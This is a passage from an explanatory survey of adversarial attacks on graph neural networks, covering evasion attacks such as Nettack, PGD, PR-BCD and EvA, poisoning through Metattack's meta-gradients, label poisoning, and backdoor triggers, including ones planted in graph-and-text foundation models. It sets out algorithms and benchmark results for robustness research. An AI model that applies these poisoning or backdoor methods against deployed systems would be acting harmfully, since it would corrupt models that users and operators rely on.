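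The results for DeepWalk are the most surprising, because that model has little in common with the surrogate. Nettack changed only edges in that test, whereas elsewhere it could also change words. On the surrogate itself, changing edges did more damage than changing words, and an attack that did both needed about three changes on average to get a target misclassified.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, comes from attacks on images. On graphs, it flips the edges for which the gradient predicts the largest effect. Zügner and colleagues plotted these predictions against the true effects and found that they often disagreed, sometimes even about whether a flip would help or hurt. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but flipping an edge switches an entry of the adjacency matrix A between 0 and 1.

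Nettack's direct attacks also did considerable damage when limited to the tenth of the graph nearest the target. Zügner and colleagues trained the surrogate on that part alone, then copied the chosen changes into the full graph before training the GCN. The result is plausible because a two-layer GCN is so local. A tenth of Cora-ML is 281 papers, which usually includes the target's whole receptive field and many potential neighbours from other classes.

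### Treating edges as fractions

Nettack attacks one target at a time. To lower accuracy across a whole graph, an attacker has to divide a budget among hundreds of nodes, and scoring every flip for every node is slow. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) returned to gradients in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, but let edges change by fractions instead of only adding or removing them whole.

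Their method gives every pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair alone and 1 flips it. If s is 0.3, a missing edge becomes an edge of weight 0.3, and an existing edge keeps a weight of 0.7. The GCN's formula works just as well with fractional weights, so one calculation gives the gradient g of the attack loss with respect to all the pairs at once. The attack repeats the step

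s ← Π( s + ηg )

where η is the step size and Π is a projection that brings the numbers back within the budget. The projection subtracts the same amount from every number and clips the results to between 0 and 1. With a budget of one flip, for example, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 add up to 1.8. Subtracting 0.3 and setting the negative result to zero gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to one. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

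After 200 steps, the attack turns the fractions back into edges. It treats each s as the probability of flipping that pair, draws 20 random graphs, and keeps the most damaging one within the budget.

Xu and colleagues attacked a trained GCN with a budget of 5% of the edges and measured errors on 1,000 test papers. They compared their attack with DICE, a simple rule that deletes edges within classes and inserts edges between classes, and with a greedy attack that also uses gradients.

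| Share misclassified | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD with a margin loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

DICE raised the error rate by less than one percentage point on either graph, even though every change it makes lowers homophily. Random links were much more effective as an attack in Nettack's tests because they all went to a single target. With only about one change for every four test papers, an attacker has to pick nodes whose predicted class can be changed by a single edge.

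### Random blocks for large graphs

PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) estimate that it needs about 20 GB for PubMed. For a network of 2.4 million products, the full adjacency matrix alone would take 24 terabytes.

Almost all of those numbers end up at zero, because the attacker can flip only a few edges. Geisler and colleagues' attack, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), therefore stores only a random block of pairs at a time:

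1. Draw a random block of pairs and set s to zero for each.
2. Calculate the gradient for these pairs only, take a step, and project back to the budget.
3. Keep the pairs whose s is above zero and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are above zero, replace the half with the lowest values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the values.
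5. Draw the final edges at random from the fractions, as in PGD.

PR-BCD keeps promising node pairs in the block while it samples new ones. On a large graph, most pairs never enter the block. Leaving them out seems to matter less than one might expect, perhaps because many different edges can do similar damage. With a budget of 10% of the edges on Cora-ML, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and full PGD lowered it to 66.2%. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, although running the attack longer helped compensate.

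This saving allowed tests on much larger graphs. On a citation graph of 170,000 papers, training a GCN and attacking it together took less than two minutes. On the product network, changing about 2% of the edges lowered accuracy to below 60%, roughly what a neural network that doesn't use the edges achieves there.

PR-BCD can also attack single nodes, and it was slightly stronger than Nettack in Geisler and colleagues' tests on Cora-ML. They attribute this to Nettack's linear surrogate. Their comparison with SGA, which uses the same kind of surrogate, better shows how much the surrogate weakens an attack. On the graph of 170,000 papers, with a budget of a quarter of each target's degree, PR-BCD changed the GCN's prediction for 92% of the targets and SGA for 58%. When the victim was the linear model, PR-BCD succeeded on 91% and SGA on 83%. The edges SGA chose therefore worked fairly well against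 the model it had optimised against, but much less well against the GCN.

### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

Gradient attacks maximise a smoother attack loss instead of the number of errors. A slight change to an edge weight almost never changes a predicted class, so the gradient of accuracy is zero nearly everywhere. The attack loss was usually cross-entropy, the same loss that training minimises.

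Suppose there are two classes and the model gives one node's true class a probability of 0.05, so the node is already misclassified. Lowering that probability to 0.01 raises the node's cross-entropy by 1.61 but causes no new error. Lowering another node's true-class probability from 0.51 to 0.49 causes an error but raises its cross-entropy by only 0.04. An attack that maximises total cross-entropy will therefore target the first node over the second.

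When Geisler and colleagues attacked PubMed with a budget of 1% of the edges, using cross-entropy as the loss, much of the budget went to nodes that the model had already misclassified. On large graphs, the loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same. A margin loss can stop counting a node once it is misclassified, but it still gives equal weight to progress on all correctly classified nodes, so in the worst case an attack could use its whole budget on confident predictions without changing any of them.

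The obvious repair is to apply cross-entropy to correctly classified nodes only. This roughly doubled the drop in accuracy for a greedy attack but barely helped PGD. Once a node crosses the boundary it no longer contributes to the gradient, so the projection can shrink the edges that moved it there and the node drifts back. Geisler and colleagues solved this with

tanh( highest score of any other class − score of the true class )

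where the scores are those before softmax. The curve is steepest when the two scores are equal and nearly flat when they are far apart. At a difference of 2 in either direction, its slope is only 7% of the maximum. The attack therefore concentrates on nodes near the boundary, and it still gains a little by pushing them safely past it.

### Adding a limit at each node

LR-BCD, an attack by Gosch and colleagues, is PR-BCD with a different projection, one that also respects a local budget at each node. Subtracting the same amount from every value cannot enforce a separate limit at each node, and computing the exact projection is known to be hard. LR-BCD instead goes through the candidate pairs from the largest value to the smallest and keeps as much of each value as the global budget and the local budgets of both nodes allow.

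Suppose each node may gain or lose one edge, and the attack has three candidate edges, a–b with a score of 0.9, a–c with 0.8 and c–d with 0.3. In its final selection, LR-BCD accepts a–b, skips a–c because a has no budget left, and then accepts c–d, even though a–c has a higher score.

On PubMed, with a global budget of 25%, a GCN's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 39.3% under PR-BCD and to 52.8% under LR-BCD. Part of that difference is due to LR-BCD's stricter limits, and some may be due to its greedy projection, which doesn't always find the best edges within those limits.

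### Searching without gradients

Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to design an attack that needs only the predicted classes. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Here, the program changes edges one at a time and receives a reward at the end, +1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 if it doesn't. It chooses one end of each edge and then the other, so on Cora it makes two choices among 2,708 nodes instead of comparing millions of pairs.

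For comparison, Dai and colleagues also built a gradient attack and a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining and altering them. In the experiments on node classification, each attack could delete a single edge within two links of the target. These are the resulting accuracies of a GCN:

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 71.6% | 79.9% |
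| Random deletion | 78.5% | 67.6% | 79.0% |
| Gradient | 71.3% | 63.0% | 72.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 71.2% | 63.7% | 72.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 62.7% | 72.8% |
| Every deletion tried | 70.7% | 62.5% | 71.8% |

All three methods came within about a point of the best possible result, mainly because the task is easy. A typical paper has so few edges nearby that an attacker can try every deletion, and with a budget of one change, the attacker doesn't have to consider how changes interact. The table doesn't show how the methods would compare if the attacker could insert edges or make several changes.

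The reinforcement learner's one advantage is that it can apply what it has learned to new targets without querying the model. On 500 unseen Cora papers, it lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, about half the drop achieved by trying every deletion.

### EvA's evolutionary search

For several years, gradient attacks did clearly better than genetic algorithms. Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that the early versions failed because of poor design choices. Their attack, EvA, starts with a population of random candidates, each a list of pairs to flip, and repeats four steps:

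1. Apply each list to the graph, run the model, and record the accuracy on the nodes under attack.
2. Keep the lists that lower accuracy most, and select parents by comparing small random groups and taking the best of each.
3. Create new lists by joining part of one parent to part of another.
4. Replace some pairs at random, always choosing at least one end from the nodes under attack that the model still classifies correctly.

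EvA needs no gradient, so it can use accuracy as its objective instead of a substitute such as the tanh loss. This was the most important change. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, a version close to Dai and colleagues' genetic algorithm left a GCN with 78.9% accuracy. Better-targeted replacements in step 4 lowered this to 72.5%. Using accuracy as the objective, without those replacements, lowered it to 54.0%, and both changes together lowered it to 53.0%.

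On average across the experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best earlier attack. The following results are for a GCN on Cora-ML in the inductive setting. Each budget is a percentage of the edges that touch the test nodes, so 5% allows only about 80 changes for roughly 280 test papers.

| Attack | Budget 2% | Budget 10% | Budget 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 73.2% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
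| EvA | 69.0% | 42.0% | 35.4% |
| LR-BCD (with local budgets) | 75.9% | 64.4% | 57.4% |
| EvA with local budgets | 69.8% | 56.1% | 52.9% |

At 2% and 10%, EvA did more damage with local budgets than PR-BCD did without them. PR-BCD could also have chosen any set of edges that obeys the local budgets, so it missed better solutions. Giving PR-BCD more memory or more steps made no noticeable difference, whereas EvA kept improving with larger populations and more rounds.

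The results for single targets suggest that interactions between edges are one reason. PR-BCD was better when it could change only one edge, and EvA was better from two edges upwards. With up to ten changes per node on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. (For a single target, EvA also has to use the tanh loss, because an accuracy of 0 or 1 gives no hint that a candidate is getting closer.)

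EvA's advantage varies across datasets and budgets. On a network of computer products, its lead over PR-BCD shrank from 4.3 points at a budget of 1% to 1.9 points at 10%. In the transductive setting on Cora-ML, a GCN's accuracy differed by at most about two points between the three attacks that Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared at budgets of 15% and 20%. On the graph of 170,000 papers, plain EvA was slightly weaker than PR-BCD at 1%. EvA did better when it split the test nodes into groups and attacked one group after another, which lowered accuracy at a budget of 10% from 63.5% to 47.6%. Splitting the nodes also helped PR-BCD.

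EvA needs only the model's outputs, but it needs them for every candidate in every round. A defender testing their own model can easily provide them, but an outsider sending so many altered graphs to a running service would probably attract attention. Because EvA needs only outputs, it can also attack other objectives, including the certificates that are supposed to guarantee a prediction.

### What a failed attack shows

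An attack gives only an upper limit on a model's worst-case accuracy, since a better search could find a more harmful change. That limit can be far too high. On Cora, changing 5% of the edges lowers a GCN's accuracy by less than a point with DICE but by almost ten with PGD. PR-BCD was among the strongest attacks available before EvA, and the 58.5% accuracy it left on Cora-ML was still more than 16 points too high. A defence that raises accuracy under one attack by ten points may have made the model more robust, or it may only have made that attack's search harder.

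A defender can't rely on one attack to test every model. In one set of 20 evasion tests in Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, a version of PR-BCD did best in all five tests on a GCN but in only two of the 15 on other models. It makes more sense to run several attacks and count a prediction as robust only if none of them changes it.

Some of the newest attacks are designed to need less access to the model or the graph. *Blackknife* (2026) never queries the model. It observes only the direct neighbours of its targets, trains a surrogate model on them, and rewires edges so that every target keeps its degree. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) again uses reinforcement learning, but to insert new nodes. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) inserts nodes using an evolutionary search, and it targets models that combine a GNN with an LLM. These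 attacks show what an attacker with limited access can do, but a defender who wants to know the worst case still needs to test against attacks with full access.

For small enough problems, an exact method can replace the search. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents a tool that determines whether any harmful change to the edges exists within the budget. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) presents another such tool and compares it with an earlier one on tasks that allow at most two deletions. For insertions, the new tool's answer is exact only for a list of candidate edges that the user supplies, so it would miss a harmful edge outside the list.

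## How poisoning works through training

When an attacker changes a graph before training, each false edge can do harm by altering the weights the model learns or the neighbourhoods it averages over when it makes predictions. In a two-layer GCN, altered neighbourhoods affect only nodes within two edges of the change, while altered weights can affect every node in the graph.

A model can be vulnerable to poisoning even if changing the graph's edges after training has no effect on it. Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020), in *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks*, trained a GCN together with a second network that uses only node features and learns to match the GCN's predictions. After training, only the second network classifies nodes, so edges no longer matter. But false edges present during training can still mislead the GCN, and the second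 network may then learn the GCN's mistakes.

### Differentiating through training

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, by Zügner and Günnemann, introduced an attack now known as Metattack, which estimates how each edge would change the trained weights. Metattack treats the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that is normally fixed before training. Researchers already knew how to calculate how a small change in a hyperparameter affects the loss after training, and used this to improve models. Metattack does the same calculation for every entry of the adjacency matrix A, but looks for changes that make the trained model worse.

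Suppose training takes T steps of gradient descent with learning rate α:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇θ L_train(A, θₜ)

Every step uses A, so the final weights θ_T depend on the graph. The derivative of the attack loss with respect to the graph, called the meta-gradient, therefore has two terms:

∂L_atk/∂A + (∂L_atk/∂θ_T) × (dθ_T/dA)

The direct term, on the left, measures the effect of an edge when the weights stay the same. The training term, on the right, measures its effect through the weights. To get dθ_T/dA, Metattack works through the training steps in turn, a procedure known as unrolling:

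dθₜ₊₁/dA = dθₜ/dA − α d/dA [ ∇θ L_train(A, θₜ) ]

The toy model with a single weight w shows what the training term adds. Its only labelled node belongs to class A and has a neighbourhood average m of 0.47. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−wm)), and training takes one step from w = 0 with a learning rate of 1. This gives w = m/2 = 0.23. A distant unlabelled node whose average is 0.5 then gets a score of 0.12, which puts it in class A.

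If an attacker links the labelled node to a node at −1 with an edge of strength s, the labelled node's average becomes (1.4 − s)/(3 + s). This average initially falls at a rate of 0.49 per unit of s, so the distant node's score falls at a rate of 0.12. The direct term for the distant node is zero because the new edge is nowhere near it, so an attacker who ignored training would have no reason to add the edge. The gradient gives only an estimate of the edge's effect. It predicts that one full-strength link would push the distant node's score just below zero, but the true score would be 0.025, and flipping the class takes two links.

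Metattack therefore makes one change at a time and recalculates:

1. Train a linear GCN on the known labels, and use its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as pseudo-labels.
2. Start again from random weights and train this surrogate model on the current graph for 100 steps.
3. Calculate the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the pseudo-labels, and its meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
4. Reverse the sign for pairs that already have an edge, because the only possible change there is a deletion.
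5. Flip the pair with the highest score that passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without edges. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The attacker trains the surrogate on the real labels and uses the pseudo-labels only to measure the damage, in place of the unknown true classes. A simpler option is to maximise the loss on the labelled nodes, assuming that a model that cannot fit its training data will also do badly on the unlabelled nodes.

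Some pseudo-labels are wrong, but this seems to matter little. In *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave Metattack the true labels instead. With a budget of 10% of the edges on Cora, the attack reduced a GCN's accuracy to 71.3%, compared with 71.6% with pseudo-labels. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), which attacks a model through requests to delete some of its training data, still relies on a surrogate's pseudo-labels.

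Memory is a more serious limit. Metattack needs a gradient for each of the N² entries of the adjacency matrix and must store the weights from all T training steps. On Cora-ML, that means about 7.9 million gradients and 2 million stored weights. On PubMed, it means 389 million gradients, so graph size soon matters far more than the length of training. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that an ordinary graphics card could handle about 20,000 nodes.

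The attack is also slow, because every flip requires a new training run. Li and colleagues needed 129 seconds to change 5% of the edges in CiteSeer, compared with 7 seconds for PGD. A less demanding approximation treats the weights at each training step as constants and adds up the ordinary gradients from each step, so the weights don't have to be stored.

### What Metattack achieved

Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes and measured errors on the other 90%. The attacker knew the graph, the features and the given labels, but nothing about the victim model. With a budget of 5% of the edges, a GCN trained on the altered graph misclassified these shares of the unlabelled nodes:

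| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Direct term only | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Approximation, loss on labelled nodes | 21.8% | 31.9% | 11.9% |
| Metattack, loss on labelled nodes | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Metattack, loss on pseudo-labels | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| Metattack, loss on true labels | 21.0% | 34.2% | 25.6% |

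Without the training term, the attack had almost no effect on the two citation networks. The approximation was often nearly as good as the full calculation when both used the labelled nodes.

The damage at first grew faster than the number of edges the attacker could change. On Cora-ML, Metattack with pseudo-labels raised the error rate by 0.4 points when it could change 1% of the edges, 7.9 points at 5%, and 17.9 points at 10%. The attack was considerably weaker when the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes. With 10% of the edges open to change, it then raised the error rate to 21.2% on Cora-ML, compared with 34.5% under full knowledge, and barely affected a GCN on CiteSeer.

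On CiteSeer, Metattack changed 5% of the edges and made the GCN less accurate than logistic regression on the words alone. This budget allows 188 changes, about one for every ten unlabelled papers. A column network also became less accurate than logistic regression, falling to 67.8%. Both graph models had been more accurate than logistic regression before the attack, but neither had exceeded 72%. With this many labels, the edges were adding about four points at most, so a small drop in accuracy was enough to cancel that advantage.

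### Separating the weights from the neighbourhoods

To find out which kind of harm mattered more, Zügner and Günnemann trained one GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. They then tested both sets of weights on both graphs:

| Accuracy | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting on the clean graph | 85% | 52% |
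| Predicting on the poisoned graph | 83% | 49% |

Poisoning did almost all of its damage through the trained weights. Restoring the original edges after training recovered only three points, and weights trained on the original graph worked nearly as well on the poisoned graph as on the original.

This can probably be reconciled with Erdogan and colleagues' finding that poisoning did far less damage when the test nodes arrived after the attack. At their budget of 5%, their inductive attack lowered a GCN's accuracy by seven points on Cora, close to the roughly eight points Metattack took off on Cora-ML with the same budget. Their transductive attack had enough changes to alter most test nodes' neighbourhoods directly, whereas Metattack had about 400 changes for more than 2,500 unlabelled nodes.

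Li and colleagues separated the two kinds of harm in another way. They ran PGD on Cora with two different losses and a budget of 10%, then tested each resulting set of edges as both an evasion attack and a poisoning attack. The GCN's accuracy on the clean graph was 83.6%.

| Loss that PGD maximised | Changes touching a labelled node | Accuracy under evasion | Accuracy under poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
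| On labelled nodes | 99.8% | 83.4% | 77.9% |
| On unlabelled nodes, with pseudo-labels | 26% | 81.9% | 83.6% |

Edges around the labelled nodes did harm only if they were present during training. Edges among the unlabelled nodes slightly harmed a fixed model but not a retrained one. The evasion result probably understates the harm altered neighbourhoods can do, because PGD used cross-entropy here and so wasted changes on nodes that the model already misclassified.

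Li and colleagues argue that poisoning should be able to do at least as much harm as evasion, because an attacker can make the same changes around the test nodes before training. But their table shows that edges chosen for a fixed model can lose their effect after retraining, because the model adjusts to the altered graph.

### Where the harmful edges fall

About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were insertions, and most of these joined nodes of different classes. But every edge that DICE inserts also joins nodes of different classes, and DICE did little damage, so the choice of nodes must matter too. Zügner and Günnemann found no clear difference between the inserted edges and the original ones in node degree, the distance between the two nodes, or the number of shortest paths that ran through the edge.

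With 10% of the nodes in Cora labelled, Li and colleagues found that 251 of Metattack's 253 changes touched at least one labelled node. If the changes had followed the pattern of the original edges, about 80% would have joined two unlabelled nodes. *Dealing with the Unevenness* also found that Metattack and similar attacks distribute their changes unevenly.

Most of the harmful edges joined a labelled node to an unlabelled one, so they could have worked through either node. To find out which, Li and colleagues made these edges one-way. The attack did more damage than the original when only the labelled nodes received information through these edges, and became much weaker when only the unlabelled nodes did.

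This helps explain why DICE is so ineffective. It spreads false neighbours over the whole graph, so labelled and unlabelled nodes change in similar ways, and weights that suit the altered labelled nodes still suit the unlabelled ones. Li and colleagues describe a successful attack as creating a distribution shift, a difference between the neighbourhood averages of training and test nodes in the same class.

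One test of this used a simple attack that needs no gradients. When few nodes are labelled, the attack picks labelled nodes with below-average degrees and links them at random to low-degree nodes of other classes. On CiteSeer, it took less than a quarter of a second and did about as much damage as Metattack, or more when the budget was small. This is good evidence that much of Metattack's strength comes from where it adds edges, but it is less direct evidence for the theory of distribution shift.

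### Why few labels make poisoning stronger

Suppose a graph has N nodes with k edges each, of which a share t is labelled, and the attacker adds a share Δ of the existing edges. The graph has Nk/2 edges, so the attacker adds ΔNk/2. If every new edge joins two labelled nodes, each labelled node gains

2 × (ΔNk/2) / (tN) = Δk/t

false neighbours. With four edges per node and a budget of 5%, this comes to two false neighbours if 10% of the nodes are labelled, but only 0.4 if half are. For edges that join a labelled node to an unlabelled one, the numbers are half as large. Li and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the distribution shift grows as t shrinks. They did not prove that accuracy must fall with it, but their experiments on Cora with a 10% budget fit the theory well.

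The middle three columns of the table below show how densely Metattack's changes fell in each part of the graph, relative to the original edges. A value of 1 means that a part's share of the changes matched its share of the original edges.

| Nodes labelled | Two labelled nodes | One of each | Two unlabelled nodes | Clean accuracy | After Metattack | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9 | 4.9 | 0.01 | 83.6% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
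| 50% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 87.2% | 83.1% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 93.7% | 79.4% | 93.5% |

Metattack did the least damage when there were equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled nodes. It was strong again when 90% of the nodes were labelled, but this time because the few unlabelled nodes were easy to surround with false neighbours. PGD, which here maximised the loss on labelled nodes, kept changing those nodes' neighbourhoods and had almost no effect.

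The training term lets Metattack adapt. When Li and colleagues fixed the surrogate's weights after training on the clean graph and kept the loss on pseudo-labels, the attack moved to the unlabelled nodes, and the GCN's accuracy was 82.8% with 10% of nodes labelled. With 80% labelled, retraining the surrogate but omitting the training term worked almost as well as using the full meta-gradient, because the altered neighbourhoods caused most of the damage in that setting. Accuracy was 81.4% without the term and 80.3% with the full meta-gradient.

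### Is the focus on labelled nodes a weakness?

In *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) see Metattack's preference for labelled nodes as a bias. On CiteSeer, they found that the direct term of the meta-gradient was about equally large across the graph, while the training term was much larger for pairs that included a labelled node, because the surrogate's training loss involves only labelled nodes. Metattack could therefore overlook a harmful edge between two unlabelled nodes.

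Removing the training term spread the changes more evenly but made the attack much weaker. Yoon and colleagues instead gave the surrogate a loss that also covers unlabelled nodes. Their attack, Metacon, makes a randomly altered copy of the graph and trains the surrogate to give each node similar class probabilities in both versions, and different nodes different probabilities. This contrastive loss needs no labels. Comparing every pair of nodes takes a lot of computation, so a faster version, Metacon-D, compares the columns of the probability matrix, which has one column per class.

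With 10% of the nodes labelled and 5% of the edges changed, a GCN trained on the altered graph had these accuracies:

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 73.9% | 95.0% | 85.3% |
| Metattack | 76.9% | 65.9% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| Metacon-D | 75.3% | 63.9% | 75.2% | 75.7% |

Metacon-D was stronger than Metattack on all four graphs, but by at most two points. If Metattack had been missing many of the best edges, correcting the bias should have helped more. With so few labels, concentrating on the labelled nodes seems mostly right.

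### Poisoning models that use language models

More recent work applies these attacks to other models and tasks. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses meta-gradients to attack models that predict missing edges. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) retrains the projector on graphs altered by Nettack or Metattack. The projector is the component that converts graph information into input for an LLM.

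Better text features seem to make poisoning less effective. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, combined eight ways of representing text with three GNNs and tested the 24 resulting models against six attacks on the edges and three on the text. The models lost a smaller share of their accuracy than a baseline with simpler text features, especially when the attacker made many changes.

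The language models could have already seen the test papers and their classes during pre-training, so Ma and colleagues included a citation dataset released after many of the models. They found no systematic link between such leakage and robustness. They attribute the improvement to representations that carry more information about each node's class. An attack that changed both edges and text was more effective than one that changed only edges or only text.

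### Poisoning the labels

An attacker can also change some of the training labels instead of the graph. These labels affect a GCN's predictions only through the weights. In the toy model, changing the one label from A to B makes w negative, as two false edges did. In both cases, the model learns to associate a class with the wrong neighbourhood average.

A few false labels can do a lot of harm because the training set has so few labels. The usual Cora training set has 20 labelled papers per class, so flipping three labels in one class corrupts 15% of its examples, and the model applies what it learns from them to the whole graph. In *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) distinguish label poisoning, in which an attacker picks the labels whose change will do the most damage, from ordinary labelling mistakes,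 which occur at random.

Finding them is again a bi-level problem, and existing attacks simplify the training step. LafAK replaces the GNN with a linear model, while others use a kernel method that approximates the result of training. NIPA, a related attack described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, adds fake nodes before training and uses reinforcement learning to choose their edges and labels. Scarce labels also make it harder to prove that a model can withstand poisoning, as Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*.

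### Backdoors

The attacks above lower accuracy as soon as the defender trains on the altered data, so a defender with reliable test labels might notice. A backdoor attack tries to leave ordinary predictions unchanged. Before training, the attacker attaches a trigger, such as a small group of extra nodes, to some training nodes, so the model learns to associate the trigger with a chosen class. After training, the attacker attaches the same kind of trigger to another node, which the model then assigns to the chosen class. A fraudster could use this to make an account look honest.

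A backdoor therefore needs both poisoning and a change at prediction time. The poisoned model should behave normally until the trigger is added, and adding the trigger to a model that was not poisoned is an ordinary evasion attempt. The attacker may not need false labels. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies clean-label backdoors, in which the poisoned training nodes keep their correct labels.

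Planting a backdoor while keeping ordinary predictions intact can be difficult. In *Trojaning the Alignment*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing graph backdoor to three foundation models that combine graphs with text. On two citation networks, the trigger produced the chosen class in only 26% to 43% of cases, and one model's accuracy on clean Cora nodes fell from 67.3% to 13.8%, which any routine test would reveal. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the nodes' unaltered text, which pulls their representations back towards the true class. Their own attack places triggers in both the graph and the text. It assumes that the attacker can alter a public training graph and supplies the text encoder that the victim uses.

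## Which nodes, graphs and models are easiest to change

Most success rates so far come from papers that introduced an attack and used their own targets, budgets and victim models, so they are a poor guide to which nodes and models are most exposed. Ngo and colleagues ran seven attacks on six graphs under a single protocol, which allows a fairer comparison. Several other recent studies compare ordinary GNNs with newer models that use a language model or a transformer.

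### Seven attacks under one protocol

Ngo and colleagues used 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for choosing settings such as the number of layers, and 80% for testing. They drew five random splits of each graph, tuned every model on each split, and repeated each experiment three times. The attacker knew the graph and the training labels but not the victim model.

The four undefended victim models were a GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN (which adds up the neighbours' features instead of averaging them) and PNA (which combines several ways of summarising the neighbours). Six of the attacks came from earlier papers. The seventh, L¹D-RND, is a deliberately simple baseline that picks edges using only node degrees and features, without gradients or a surrogate model.

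Each run targeted 50 nodes that the victim model classified correctly before the attack. Ten had the highest degrees, ten the lowest, ten the widest margins and ten the narrowest, and the other ten were chosen at random. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN misclassified after a single edge change, without retraining. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are homophilous, while Squirrel and Chameleon are heterophilous.

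| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.2% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 24.9% | 21.9% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 28.1% | 33.7% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 25.5% | 35.6% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 25.5% | 34.1% | 47.7% | 44.0% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 34.5% | 29.6% | 69.9% | 58.0% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 23.5% | 34.3% | 52.0% | 45.5% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 25.6% | 35.9% | 13.3% | 23.5% |

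On the citation networks, the best attack flipped the predictions for about a third of the target nodes by altering one edge, and the six published attacks had fairly similar success rates. With five edges altered, success rates reached about 70% on Cora and CiteSeer.

Retraining the victim on the altered graph usually made attacks more successful. Averaged over the three citation networks and four victims, Nettack's success with one edge rose from 27.8% to 32.5%. As noted earlier, part of this rise may come from retraining itself. Every attack chose its edges against a surrogate with fixed weights, so an attack that accounts for training, such as Metattack, might gain more. On OGBN-Arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers and a much larger training set, SGA's success against a GCN was identical before and after retraining at every budget from one to five edges.

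### Well-connected nodes are hard to flip

On the citation networks, the victim models misclassified high-degree targets in only 5% to 28% of cases, even with no defence and after retraining. Predictions for low-degree nodes and nodes with narrow margins were much easier to change. The effect of degree is expected when a model averages over neighbours, because a new neighbour has to outweigh all the old ones.

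Ngo and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated how well attacks work because they left out high-degree nodes. Most of those studies copied Nettack's method of choosing targets, which picks some nodes by their margins and the rest at random, without regard to degree. A random sample from a citation network contains few high-degree nodes. Many real networks have a much higher average degree than Cora, so attack success rates measured on Cora may not apply to them.

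The criticism is fair for claims about GNNs in general, but the new target set is also biased. Hubs make up a fifth of it, far more than their share of a citation network, so its averages probably understate how easily an attacker can change the prediction for an ordinary Cora paper. Neither set measures the share of all nodes that are vulnerable.

The fixed budget also favours hubs. Five new edges more than double the neighbourhood of a typical Cora paper but add only 5% to that of a paper with 100 links. Nettack's original budget, the node's degree plus two, would allow 102 changes around the paper with 100 links. Whether a hub is safe in practice depends on how easily the attacker can add edges. A spammer who can create links freely may have little trouble adding 100.

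### Homophily changes which attack works

Homophily affected both the average damage and which attacks did best. Nettack had the best average rank on the homophilous graphs, 1.6 out of seven, but fell to 5.5 on the heterophilous ones. FGA, which flips the edges with the largest gradients, improved from 3.1 to 1.9. Testing a GCN on Squirrel with Nettack alone would suggest that changing one edge is almost harmless, but PR-BCD can change the predictions for 70% of the targets that way.

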